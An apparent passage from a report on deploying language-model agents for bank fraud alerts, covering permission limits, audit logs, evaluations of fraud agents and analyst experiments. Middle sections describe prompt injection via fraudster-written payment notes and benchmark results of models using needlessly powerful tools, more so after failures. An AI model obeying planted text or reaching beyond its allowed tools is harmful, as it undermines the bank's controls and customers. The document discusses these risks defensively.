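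Caps on calls and rows limit the damage when something goes wrong. With 20 calls of 200 rows each, the agent can read at most 4,000 rows per alert. The caps can cause omissions, so an agent that reaches a cap should mark the file as incomplete and pass it on. They also do little to limit how much the agent reads across many alerts. Over the hypothetical firm's 5,795 alerts, the same caps would permit about 23 million rows. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on aggregation one of the field's main unsolved problems. The finished case files add to the risk because they gather scattered data into one place worth attacking.

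The agent in the table has no email tool or web browser, and the gateway sends outside services only the fields that the bank has listed. Data can still leave the bank in two less obvious ways. If another company hosts the language model, every record that the agent reads goes to that company, which is why Naik and colleagues' system masks names first. The summary can also leak data if it displays web links or images, because the analyst's browser may contact an outside server to load them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks of this kind from customer-service chatbots. Showing case files as plain text prevents these leaks.

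Approval works only if the receiving system enforces it. The payments system should extend a hold only after a confirmation from the analyst's own login, valid for that payment and that length of time. It should ignore the word "approved" in the agent's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the actual external effect. The prompt should therefore read "Hold $4,800 to this payee until 18:00" rather than "Continue?", so that the analyst can check what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so a bank should ask for few approvals and not give the agent tools for actions it rarely needs.

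The gateway keeps the logs because the agent shouldn't be able to alter or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. A fraud agent's log should include refused calls and record the agent under its own identity, not an analyst's. The log will be large and full of customer data, so it needs access limits too.

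### Why a prompt is not enough

Writing the limits into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts, would be much less work, and models follow such instructions most of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models avoid unnecessarily powerful tools on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three unnecessarily powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while an untried narrow one was still available. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so least often, in 14 tasks (2.6%), as calculated from the published results.

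Temporary faults, such as a lost connection, made the models less careful. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Bank systems time out regularly, so a fraud agent whose search of the call-centre notes fails twice might turn to a tool that exports everyone's calls for the day, if it has one.

When Yang and colleagues added a security instruction to the prompt, the models they tried it on used powerful tools less often, but the benefit shrank once tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training made Qwen2.5-7B much more likely to refuse harmful requests, yet the model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at reducing such use worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%, which is still far too high for a bank.

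Leading models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these, and the benchmark deliberately offered temptations that a well-designed fraud agent would rarely meet. Still, even a rate of 2.6% would mean about 150 alerts at the hypothetical firm. Without the powerful tool, the rate would be zero for every model. Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use less authority and likewise concluded, in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, that such training is a useful addition to permission checks but does not replace them.

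### When reading has side effects

A read-only credential stops the agent from changing the bank's records, but a lookup can still have effects elsewhere. When the bank asks an outside company about Reyes's new phone number, the company learns that the bank is interested in it. If the query includes her name, the company also learns that she is a customer. Some fraud-data services pool their members' queries, so repeated checks on one person can make her look riskier to other banks. Opening a web address from a payment note is worse, because whoever runs the site can see the visit and guess that someone is investigating.

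Credit checks leave a more formal record. In the US, a lender's inquiry about a credit application appears on the customer's credit report, where other lenders can see it, and may slightly lower the customer's credit score. Other kinds of inquiry don't affect the score, but the customer can usually see them. A fraud agent checking a payment rarely needs either kind, so the agent in the table would have to ask permission before making one.

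Data-protection law can limit what an agent reads even inside the bank. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their stated purpose. A bank would find it hard to defend an agent that pulled five years of payments for every alert in case some proved useful, since most alerts concern honest customers. The 90 days in the table are a guess at what is necessary. A bank could test this guess on closed cases by counting how often older records changed the disposition.

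Suspicious activity reports (SARs) need the strictest separation from the agent, because US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed one about her. If the agent copied "SAR filed in March" into the Reyes file, an analyst could easily mention it to the customer on the phone. Without a tool for looking up these reports, the agent will miss some useful evidence, since an earlier report about a suspected mule would be good evidence, but staff with the right clearance can make that check separately. Error messages can also reveal that a report exists, for example if a system returns "access denied" for customers with a report and "no records" for everyone else.

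### Text that a fraudster may have written

Some of the evidence comes from the people under investigation. The sender of a payment writes the note attached to it, a business picks its own merchant name, customers upload their own invoices, and call-centre notes record what the caller said. A language model reads all this in the same stream of text as the bank's instructions, so a fraudster can plant wording that the model treats as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. Gabani found that studies of language models for fraud usually omit adversarial testing, so nobody has a good estimate of how often it would work on a fraud agent.

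Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that attacks through untrusted text will sometimes work, since filters and special training make them harder but cannot rule them out. They argue that once an agent has read such text, it must be impossible for the text to trigger a consequential action. The permission table mostly meets this requirement. A misled agent still cannot move money, contact anyone or delete an entry, but it can waste its calls, stop early or write a misleading summary.

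Stricter designs also protect the choice of queries. Three of the six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe could suit fraud work:

- **Plan-then-execute:** The agent lists all its queries before it reads any results, so planted text cannot add one. This suits the required checks. But the agent could not have planned the search for Reyes's old phone, because it learned of the changed number only at step 2.
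- **Map-reduce:** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed format, such as whether the document is an invoice. Text planted in one document cannot influence the reading of another.
- **Dual LLM:** One model chooses the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns values for the first to use.

The adaptability that justifies using an agent also lets planted text steer it. This is less of a problem in the Reyes case than it looks, because only the call-centre note contained an outsider's words. The bank's own systems recorded the other evidence the agent followed, which was device records, a change of number and login times, so the agent can adapt to it freely. A second model could read the note and return a few fixed fields, such as whether the caller reported a lost phone and whether she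 passed the security questions. The first model could then go on to step 5 without seeing the note.

The thief may still corrupt those fields. If planted words caused the second model to return "phone reported lost: no", the first model might never look for the old phone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that in such designs a malicious document can still distort how that one document is handled, and in a fraud case it may be the document that matters. Making the old-phone check a required query would prevent this error but not others.

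The analyst should therefore see the original wording as well, in plain text, with its author named and any invisible characters removed. A person will often spot planted instructions at once. Such instructions are also strong evidence of fraud, since honest customers have little reason to write them to a bank's fraud software, though a few will do it as a joke. Software that detects them should record them in the file instead of deleting them.

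### How scope widens without a new permission

An agent can gain power while its permissions stay the same. Suppose the hypothetical firm lets its agent sort the queue by how suspicious each case looks. Analysts get through 5,000 of the 5,795 alerts before the holds expire, and the payments system releases the rest. The agent has in effect closed 795 alerts, though it has no tool for closing them. If its ranking were no better than chance, about 110 of those payments would be fraudulent. A good ranking would let through far fewer and would probably beat working in order of arrival, but the firm should test the agent as a system that makes decisions.

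Letting the agent fill in the disposition field also shifts the decision toward the agent, though to a lesser degree. If the field already contains "release", the analyst can agree with one keystroke but has to explain herself to disagree. Either way, the bank's records will show a human decision, even if it took two seconds. Making "close" the default goes further. If an alert closes automatically an hour after the agent labels it low-risk, the agent is closing alerts and the analyst can only veto.

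Other systems can also come to depend on the agent's output. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner reviews its permissions only at launch, while other agents gradually begin to rely on whatever it produces. At a bank, the payments team might notice that the agent's summaries are usually right and write a rule to release any payment whose file contains the phrase "probably genuine". The agent would then, in effect, be releasing payments, although nobody had changed it.

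A bank can test whether the agent's output triggers actions by asking what would happen if the output changed and no person read it. If a payment would go out sooner or a different alert would expire, the output belongs in the permission table. The bank can keep the agent's scope narrower by leaving the disposition field blank and having ordinary software order the queue by amount and time remaining. Changes to either arrangement should go through the same change control as a new tool.

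### The case for a temporary hold

Limiting the agent's powers also limits savings, because a person must still decide every case. In *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, McKinsey argues that AI often fails to produce large savings because banks mostly use it to support investigators, which raises productivity by 15 to 20%. It favours agents that can take an investigation from alert to closure. McKinsey has an interest in selling such projects, but it is right about the limit on savings.

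Speed is a better argument for letting the agent hold payments. Suppose that just after step 5, when the probability of a takeover has reached 0.93, someone starts a second payment of $1,200 from Reyes's account. The classifier gives it a low score, so software is about to send it, and no analyst is free for an hour. If the agent could hold the payment for that hour, an analyst could still decide whether to send it.

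Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *L* its amount, *u* the share of the money that the bank would fail to recover without a hold, and *C* the cost of delaying a genuine payment. Holding is worthwhile if *p* × *u* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If half the $1,200 would be unrecoverable and a delay costs $20, the agent should hold any payment with a probability of fraud above 3.2%. The average alert at the hypothetical firm has a probability of 13.8%, so an agent following this rule would hold many genuine payments. *C* is sometimes much larger. If the payment is a deposit on a flat, and the customer would lose the flat because of the delay at a cost of $2,000, the threshold rises to 77%. The agent usually can't tell which kind of payment it has.

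So a hold is only roughly reversible, and a bank that allows one should attach conditions:

- The payments system sets the length of the hold, and the agent cannot renew it.
- The agent can place a hold but never lift one. A fraudster who misleads it can then delay payments but cannot get money out.
- Ordinary software confirms a specific fact in the bank's own records, such as a login from a phone reported lost. Text written by outsiders never counts.
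- The agent can place one hold per case, and the bank caps the daily total. If the agent reaches the cap, it loses the power until a person has looked into why.
- The held payment goes to the top of an analyst's queue, and the bank decides in advance what happens if nobody reaches it in time.
- The customer receives a notice explaining how to object, sent to her old contact details as well as any new ones.

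The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. A second agent adds little if it reads the same file, as when the three model components in Tsegai and colleagues' system agreed on a wrong dismissal. The software check in the third condition is more independent.

That check also weakens the case for giving the agent the power to place holds. If a bank can specify the fact that justifies a hold, ordinary software can look for it and place the hold. The agent's judgement would help only where the warning signs are too varied to write down as a rule, and those are the cases where its judgement is hardest to check. A bank could start by having the agent record the holds it would have placed, then compare them with what analysts later decided. If most turn out to be right, the bank could allow real holds on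 small payments first, and withdraw the power if the error rate rises. Even then, the agent should not be allowed to release payments, since nobody can reverse a release once a mule has emptied the account.

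## How good agents' evidence and verdicts have been in tests

Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage it can cause, but may also limit what it finds. The two most detailed tests of fraud agents, neither of which involved a human analyst, differed widely in what they let the agent do. One agent wrote and ran its own programs over a full transaction database, and its results looked excellent. The other had only four fixed lookups, and it did slightly worse than the fraud classifier whose scores it was reviewing.

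### Evidence, verdict and rationale

A test of an agent can measure its evidence, its verdict or its rationale. In the Reyes case, the evidence is accurate if the entries match the bank's records, and complete if it includes the facts that would change a careful analyst's mind. The verdict, "probably an account takeover", is accurate if a thief did take over the account. The rationale is the agent's argument from the evidence to the verdict, and it is persuasive if analysts who read it tend to agree.

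An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If the Reyes agent had stopped after step 1, every fact in its file would have been true, but its verdict would have been wrong. An agent can also reach the right verdict by relying on a complaint it made up. Language models write fluently in both cases, so a persuasive rationale is weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

When an analyst makes the decision, the quality of the agent's evidence matters most. But most tests score the agent's verdicts instead, because that is much easier. Datasets usually label each transaction but rarely list the facts a good investigator would have found.

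### FIA, an agent that writes its own code

Shuster and colleagues first posted their Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA) in June 2025, under the earlier name FAA. The current version uses the model GPT-5 mini in five roles:

- The Orchestrator plans each step and decides when to stop.
- The Coding Agent turns the plan into a Python program that queries the transaction database and usually draws a chart.
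- The Vision Agent looks at the chart and describes any trends, clusters or outliers.
- The Report-Generating Agent writes up every step, then cuts the report down to the evidence it considers most important.
- The Detective Agent reads the short report and labels the transaction fraudulent or legitimate.

Suppose someone uses a card 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The Orchestrator has the other agents check whether the cardholder often shops that far away. The Coding Agent retrieves the past week's purchases and maps them, and the Vision Agent finds two clusters, one near home and one near the suspicious purchase. Either a trip or a copied card could explain this pattern, so the Orchestrator orders another step.

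The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine. If a program crashes, the Coding Agent receives the error message and tries again. A sandbox keeps faulty code away from other systems, but it doesn't limit what the code can read. A bank that allowed only parameterised queries would remove most of the Coding Agent's freedom.

Shuster and colleagues tested FIA on two public datasets of synthetic card payments. Sparkov has 1.85 million transactions, of which 9,651 are fraudulent. CCTD has 24.3 million legitimate transactions and 29,700 fraudulent ones. They randomly sampled 250 fraudulent and 250 legitimate transactions from each dataset.

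FIA's verdicts earned an F1 score of 0.980 on Sparkov and 0.990 on CCTD. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of transactions labelled fraud that are fraud, and recall is the share of frauds that the agent labels as fraud. On Sparkov, FIA caught 246 of the 250 frauds and wrongly labelled 6 of the 250 legitimate customers as fraudulent.

The best classifier that Shuster and colleagues could reproduce, FraudGT, scored only 0.762 on Sparkov, but they warn against comparing this directly with FIA's score. FraudGT's score covers the full test set, in which fraud is rare. With the same error rates on a balanced sample, it would score about 0.81, because there would be far fewer legitimate transactions to flag by mistake. A lower threshold would probably raise its score further, since the current one suits data in which fraud is rare. FIA wrongly labelled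 2.4% of legitimate transactions as fraud and FraudGT only about 0.05%, so some of FIA's higher recall may simply come from labelling transactions as fraud more readily.

FIA's error rates on Sparkov probably wouldn't hold for the hypothetical firm's 5,795 alerts, because most legitimate transactions in a random sample look innocent, while a rule or model has already flagged every alert in a queue as suspicious. If the rates did hold, FIA would catch 787 of the 800 frauds and wrongly accuse 120 customers.

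### FIA on borderline transactions

Shuster and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment. They ranked about half a million test transactions by how close FraudGT's score was to its threshold, then replaced FraudGT's labels with FIA's for the closest 1,500, or about 0.3%.

| | Recall before | Recall after 1,500 investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparkov | 68.0% | 74.3% |
| CCTD | 68.7% | 79.0% |

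False alarms also fell. On Sparkov, the published figures imply that precision rose from about 87% to about 99%. Overall F1 rose by 8.7 to 8.8 points across the two datasets, a large gain for so few investigations. This is the best published result for an agent working on fraud alerts, and it supports using agents in the review band, where the classifier's confidence is lowest.

The experiment didn't compare FIA with any alternative, though. A second classifier, a fixed script or a human analyst might have done as well on the same 1,500 transactions. About a quarter of the Sparkov frauds also went undetected, most of them probably because they scored too low to reach FIA.

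FIA adjusted the number of steps to the case, which a fixed script can't do. It took an average of 8.3 steps on Sparkov and 10.4 on CCTD for the 500 transactions closest to the threshold, compared with 7.2 and 8.3 for the 500 furthest from it. It is unknown whether the additional steps improved the verdicts.

The charts improved FIA's results slightly, cutting errors from 14 to 10 on the Sparkov sample and from 11 to 5 on CCTD. But they nearly doubled its input tokens per Sparkov case, from about 110,000 to about 205,000.

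Shuster and colleagues had no fraud expert available to rate the quality of the evidence, so they had two other language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate each item. The models rated every item as relevant and consistent with the rest of the report. They rated 71% to 72% of items as having a high or very high impact on how suspicious the transaction looked, and 65% to 76% as providing new knowledge.

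The perfect score for relevance is not very informative, because a test that every file passes can't separate good files from bad ones. The two models also rated only what FIA had collected, not what it missed. Using models from other companies reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing, but it doesn't show that fraud analysts would agree with the ratings. The choice of judge can also change the result. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared model judges with 26 payment professionals and found that the closest matches were models that marked their own work more harshly than other models did.

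### An agent with four fixed tools

Sharma, in July 2026, tested an agent with far less freedom. It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and had four evidence tools:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score, with the five inputs that had most affected it
- the pattern of transfers around the two accounts
- the distance from this transaction to the most similar known frauds and known legitimate transactions

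The 60 test cases were half fraud and half legitimate, and all had classifier scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent had to return "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". Sharma compared it with a simple rule that labeled as fraud every case that scored at least 0.5.

The simple threshold got 43 cases right (71.7%) and the agent got 39 (65.0%). They agreed on 52 cases, getting 37 right and 15 wrong. In the other eight, the classifier's score was above 0.5 and the agent returned "not fraud". Two of those eight were legitimate transactions, and six were frauds that the threshold had caught. The agent never used the option to escalate, even though Sharma had picked the cases because the classifier's scores for them were inconclusive.

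One of the six was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 in the simulator's unnamed currency, larger than about 94% of withdrawals. The receiving account had started with a zero balance and received transfers from nine senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. In its rationale, the agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It then cleared the transaction because the nearest legitimate example was closer, at a distance of 0.014, than the nearest fraud, at 0.072.

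The agent's evidence here was accurate and its rationale was coherent, but its verdict was wrong. It relied on the same comparison of distances in all eight disagreements and gave it too much weight. The nearest example in a large collection tends to be closer than the nearest in a small one, so if Sharma's tool held more legitimate examples than frauds, legitimate matches would often look closer by chance. Even with collections of equal size, two nearby examples are a poor substitute for a classifier trained on millions of transactions.

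A difference of four cases is too small to prove that the agent made worse decisions than the threshold. Only the eight cases where they disagreed help compare them, since the other 52 count equally for both. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, would then be 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256, or about 0.29.

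The study makes a large improvement unlikely. An exact 95% confidence interval for the share of disagreements in which the agent is right runs from about 3% to 65%. Even at 65%, with disagreements in eight of 60 cases, the agent would add only about four correct decisions per 100. The results also come from one run of one fairly old model with one prompt. This agent showed no benefit as a decision-maker, and a bank would need to run the same comparison on its own agent.

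Sharma then tried sending a case to a person when the agent disagreed with the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. That is encouraging, but Sharma designed the rule after seeing these 60 cases. No rule based on disagreement could have found the 15 cases where the agent and the classifier made the same mistake.

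### Why the two studies differ

| | Shuster and colleagues | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Synthetic card payments | Synthetic mobile-money transactions |
| Model | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Tools | Any Python program, run over the transaction database | Four fixed lookups |
| Cases | 500 random transactions per dataset, then the 1,500 nearest the threshold | 60 with scores from 0.2 to 0.8 |
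| Baseline | A classifier's results on the full test set | The classifier's score on the same 60 cases |
| Result | Large gain | No gain |

The tools probably explain more of the gap than the model does. Sharma's agent could look up only information drawn from the same data and features as the classifier, so it mostly rearranged what the score already reflected. FIA could calculate things that its classifier might never have used, such as whether a customer had shopped in a particular town before. The old-phone logins in the Reyes case are an even better example, because a classifier given only payment data could not have taken them into account.

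Sharma's agent also usually had no customer history to compare with, because most sending accounts in PaySim, the dataset Sharma used, appear in only one transaction. A stronger model would have had the same problem, but it might have given less weight to the distances or chosen to escalate.

The baselines also differ in strictness. Sharma compared the agent and the classifier on the same cases, which is the comparison that matters to a bank deciding whether to add an agent. FIA's borderline experiment is close to this comparison because it measures the change on a single test set, but FIA's headline scores of 0.980 and 0.990 are not.

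Synthetic data is a problem for both studies, and probably more for FIA. Sharma found that in PaySim, by an accident of the simulator, the change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds but in only 21.3% of legitimate transactions. A classifier that could use this pattern reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks frauds above other transactions) of 0.998, compared with 0.768 without the sender's balances.

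Simulated data can contain accidental clues to which payments are fraudulent, and an agent that can write any program is well placed to find them. Shuster and colleagues removed the word "fraud" from merchants' names in the simulated Sparkov data because it would have given the answer away, but subtler clues may remain. FIA could therefore do much worse on real payments than on simulated ones. Real frauds also change as criminals learn what gets caught.

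Neither study measures whether analysts decide better with the agent's file than without it, which would require experiments on analysts. An agent could save an analyst half an hour of searching even if its verdicts are poor, and analysts who work with an agent with good verdicts could become careless in the few cases it gets wrong.

### Stronger models and real cases

Fu and colleagues used real thefts and a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in their cryptocurrency tests. They scored only the agent's evidence, comparing the transfers it submitted with those earlier researchers had linked to each theft. In the median case, 95% of the submitted transfers were relevant, and the agent found 66% of the relevant ones.

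The averages were lower, at 81% and 60%, because the agent did very badly in some cases. It missed almost everything in the three largest thefts, but these only partly explain the lower averages. In the Bitpoint case, it found 49 of the 52 relevant transfers but listed them among 599 others. In the BadgerDAO case, its searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only six transfers. Only one of the six was relevant, and the agent had started with that one.

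GPT-6 Astra ran each case only once, so some of these failures might not recur. The earlier researchers may also have missed relevant transfers, which would make the agent look less precise than it was. Still, a strong model with good tools produced excellent evidence in most cases and nearly useless evidence in a few, which an average score doesn't show. The bad files are the main concern for a fraud team, especially if they look like the good ones.

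Retrieved evidence also improves verdicts, at least on synthetic money-laundering alerts. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a model that saw only the alert had an F1 of 0.41, worse than conventional classifiers. Giving it retrieved evidence raised this to 0.59, about the same as a classifier that used the network of transactions. The full system, with its additional checks, reached 0.62, so most of the improvement came from the evidence. This fits the explanation for Sharma's result.

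The most useful test on real fraud cases comes from JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts an analysis of each suspicious case for the company's risk experts. The system is closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent that chooses its own steps. A small language model lists possible risks, then a second pass checks them against the case data and searches the company's knowledge base for innocent explanations.

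That knowledge was essential. In one case, 20 delivery orders from the same restaurant shared an internet address. A general-purpose model took this as proof of bots or organised fraud, but JD.com's experts knew that people on a campus or in an office building often share a connection. Without the company's knowledge, the large model DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 68% of the benign cases in the offline test. A bank's agent would need similar local knowledge, such as which merchants bill under an unfamiliar name.

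In an offline test, Lu and colleagues compared verdicts with experts' labels on 1,000 cases. In a live test, they randomly sent 80% of requests to SHERLOCK and the rest to the older system, which gave experts a standard text listing the factors behind its score.

| | Older system | SHERLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, offline | 95% | 89% |
| Recall, offline | 82% | 84% |
| Benign cases wrongly flagged, offline | 4% | 10% |
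| Average review time, live | 15.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Analyses that experts accepted, live | 31% | 82% |

SHERLOCK's verdicts were no better than the older software's. At the hypothetical firm's rate of fraud, SHERLOCK would catch 16 more frauds in the queue but wrongly flag about 300 more customers. Of the risk factors it listed, 92% matched the case data, but it found only 64% of the factors that experts considered decisive. In Fu and colleagues' median case, the agent was also right about most of what it reported but missed about a third of what mattered.

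The fall in review time is the best measurement of time savings for this kind of work, because JD.com assigned cases at random. The reported rise in daily throughput, from 945 cases to 4,600, is probably the same result restated, since multiplying each figure by its review time per case gives 240 hours of review a day.

The live test did not measure whether the experts' decisions were correct. Reviews may have become faster because the experts no longer had to search for facts, or because they had stopped checking them. High acceptance fits either explanation. An expert who approved everything after a quick read would improve both live figures in the table.

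### When experts like the rationale

Experts' approval of a model's explanations is a poor measure of their accuracy. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, 26 professionals in fraud prevention, merchant risk and related areas at a global payment network rated five language models' explanations of how risky various types of merchant are. A strong majority thought all five models performed impressively, although none had seen any transaction data. The explanations may well have been correct, since the risks of a casino or a travel agency are common knowledge. But a model can sound expert without having the facts about a particular payment that an analyst needs to decide on it.

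Analysts' comments can still help a bank improve its files. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds money-mule accounts and adds a written explanation to each alert. In feedback sessions, analysts said that the explanations made alerts easier to review and that they pointed out non-financial warning signs analysts might not normally monitor. These comments are opinions, though, and don't measure the quality of the system's work.

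The same system raised the share of alerts that were correct from 61% to over 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. This improvement came from the detection model, which replaced a set of rules. The language model only wrote explanations afterwards, so it did not contribute to the improvement. Companies often introduce a new classifier and a new writing tool together, so a buyer should ask which one produced the advertised gain.

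### Speed, cost and calibration

Published research also contains very few of the operational figures a bank needs before deploying an agent. The 18 fraud sources in Gabani's July 2026 survey lack clean figures for time and cost per decision, and none measures calibration.

Time per decision determines which alerts an agent can handle. A ten-minute investigation is fast enough for a parcel that ships tomorrow but too slow for a payment the bank can hold for only five minutes. One of the 18 sources reports how long a batch of cases took, but a batch time doesn't show how long each customer would wait.

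Token counts are a poor guide to cost. At 205,000 input tokens per case, FIA would use about 1.2 billion on the hypothetical firm's queue, but the bill could vary many times over depending on the model and on discounts for repeated text. The 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues measured is more useful, but it comes from a system that handled computer-security alerts and used far fewer tokens.

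An agent is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 30% of the alerts it rates at 0.30 turn out to be fraud. A bank needs calibrated probabilities if it uses them to decide which payments to hold or which cases to review first. An agent can be right in 90% of cases and still give no useful warning about which verdicts are wrong. FIA's and Sharma's agents return labels without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

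Gabani found three sources with evidence from people or about users. Gabani counted FIA as one of them, although language models rate the evidence in FIA's current version. Another was an experiment in which 750 people saw phishing warnings, which provides evidence about the public but not about trained analysts working through a queue.

Research on content moderation reported speed or cost more often, in four of 14 sources. Gabani cautions that part of this difference may come from the search, which looked specifically for live moderation systems but not for live fraud systems. The survey also has little on fraud at banks, and its count stops in May 2026. Banks may have measured all of these things privately, and they have good reason not to publish the results, since details of how a fraud system works can help criminals avoid it.

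### FNBO's claim of halved research time

Banks mostly publish figures on time saved. In June 2026, for example, Crosman reported FNBO's claim that agents halve research time. Nasdaq Verafin's case study *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* also gives a 50% figure, but it does not cover fraud alerts. The study's public summary gives no number of cases, comparison period or control group, and does not define what counts as research time.

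The claim comes from the bank and its supplier, and no published measurement supports it for fraud. It is still believable, because sanctions alerts involve a lot of repetitive searching and JD.com measured a larger saving in a randomised test. But the saving might not carry over to fraud, where analysts may spend much of their time phoning customers or listening to calls.

From August to December 2025, the four or five investigators on FNBO's fraud team used a Pindrop tool that summarises and translates customers' phone calls and drafts case notes. The tool does not choose its own queries, so it is not an evidence-gathering agent in the sense used here. Before they had it, investigators sometimes listened to a 20-minute call to find the two minutes that mattered. Pindrop reports that the team spent 35% to 40% less time per case and handled 42% more cases.

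These two figures don't quite match. If each case took 35% to 40% less time and the team worked the same hours, it could have handled 54% to 67% more cases. Handling 42% more would take only about 30% less time per case. Some of the time saved may have gone to other work, or only cases with a phone call may have become faster. With so few people, no control group and five months of data, a change in the mix of cases could also explain part of the improvement.

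The accuracy claims are harder to use. Pindrop reports a 50% improvement in the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but credits it to signals from its existing fraud-detection product. It gives no starting accuracy, so this could mean going from 60% correct to 90%, or cutting errors from 2% to 1%. In promotional material from Nasdaq Verafin, FNBO's compliance officer, David Dawson, says Verafin's agents identify "100% of cases requiring further review" in the bank's quality checks, but an agent that marked every case for further review would also score 100%.

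## How analysts decide when a machine has prepared the case

When an analyst makes the decision, a case file is useful only if it helps her decide better, or equally well in less time. The most careful experiments on this with fraud analysts date from 2021 and 2022, before banks had language-model agents. They tested simpler machine help, namely a fraud classifier's score and a list of the inputs that had raised or lowered it.

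### The same three analysts, tested twice

Both experiments used real orders from the review band of the large online merchant described earlier. The merchant's software approved orders that scored below 500 on a scale of 0 to 1,000 (82.1% of orders) and refused those that scored above 617 (3.2%).

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts 1,300 of these orders. The analysts first worked with the order data alone, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had most affected the score, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. Three standard methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) produced the lists. The researchers had balanced the sample so that half of the orders were fraudulent, which means random guessing would have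 been about 50% accurate.

| Analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine orders refused | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and explanation | 300 per method | 56.5% to 59.7% | 25.6% to 31.1% | 10.1% to 12.7% | 43.0 to 50.3 |

When analysts could see the score, they worked faster but were no more accurate than a coin flip. The explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but the gain was not statistically significant.

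Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same analysts, new orders and a more realistic set-up. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate, and used 500 orders in each condition. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing inputs chosen at random and the other listing useless inputs, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

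| | Data only | Data and score | Real explanations | Placebo explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per order | 79.2 | 51.3 | 57.7 to 67.3 | 56.3 to 62.2 |
| Escalated | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% to 3.2% | 1.2% to 1.6% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.4% to 40.5% | 29.9% to 38.7% |
| Genuine orders refused | 18.7% | 12.0% | 8.0% to 12.1% | 9.5% to 10.0% |
| Percent dollar regret (lower is better) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.7 to 11.6 | 9.0 to 9.7 |

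This time the score helped analysts decide sooner and refuse fewer genuine orders, while they caught about as many frauds. Roughly 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each escalation to represent a senior analyst's work. Without that added time, the analysts spent about 44 seconds per order with data only and 38 with the score.

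The explanations slowed the analysts down and did not measurably improve their decisions, but they did raise confidence. Analysts said they were sure of their decision for 12% of orders with data only, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They were sure most often with LIME, which also had the worst dollar regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance. The analysts rated the placebo explanations as poor, yet their decisions were about as good with them as with the real ones.

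### What a mistake costs

Accuracy is a bad measure when only 15% of orders are fraudulent. Approving every order would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

Take an order worth *v*. If the analyst approves a fraud, the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. The analysts thought this about three times as bad as the order's value suggests, so the cost is 3*v*. If she refuses a genuine order, there is a 50% chance that the sale is lost, and a 10% chance that the customer never returns. A customer's future purchases are worth about three times the current order, so the expected cost is (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)*v*, or 0.8*v*. A missed fraud is therefore 3.75 times as costly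 as a wrong refusal of the same size. A genuine order is worth 4*v* if approved, counting the future purchases, which gives

percent dollar regret = 100 × (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of genuine orders refused) / (4 × value of all genuine orders).

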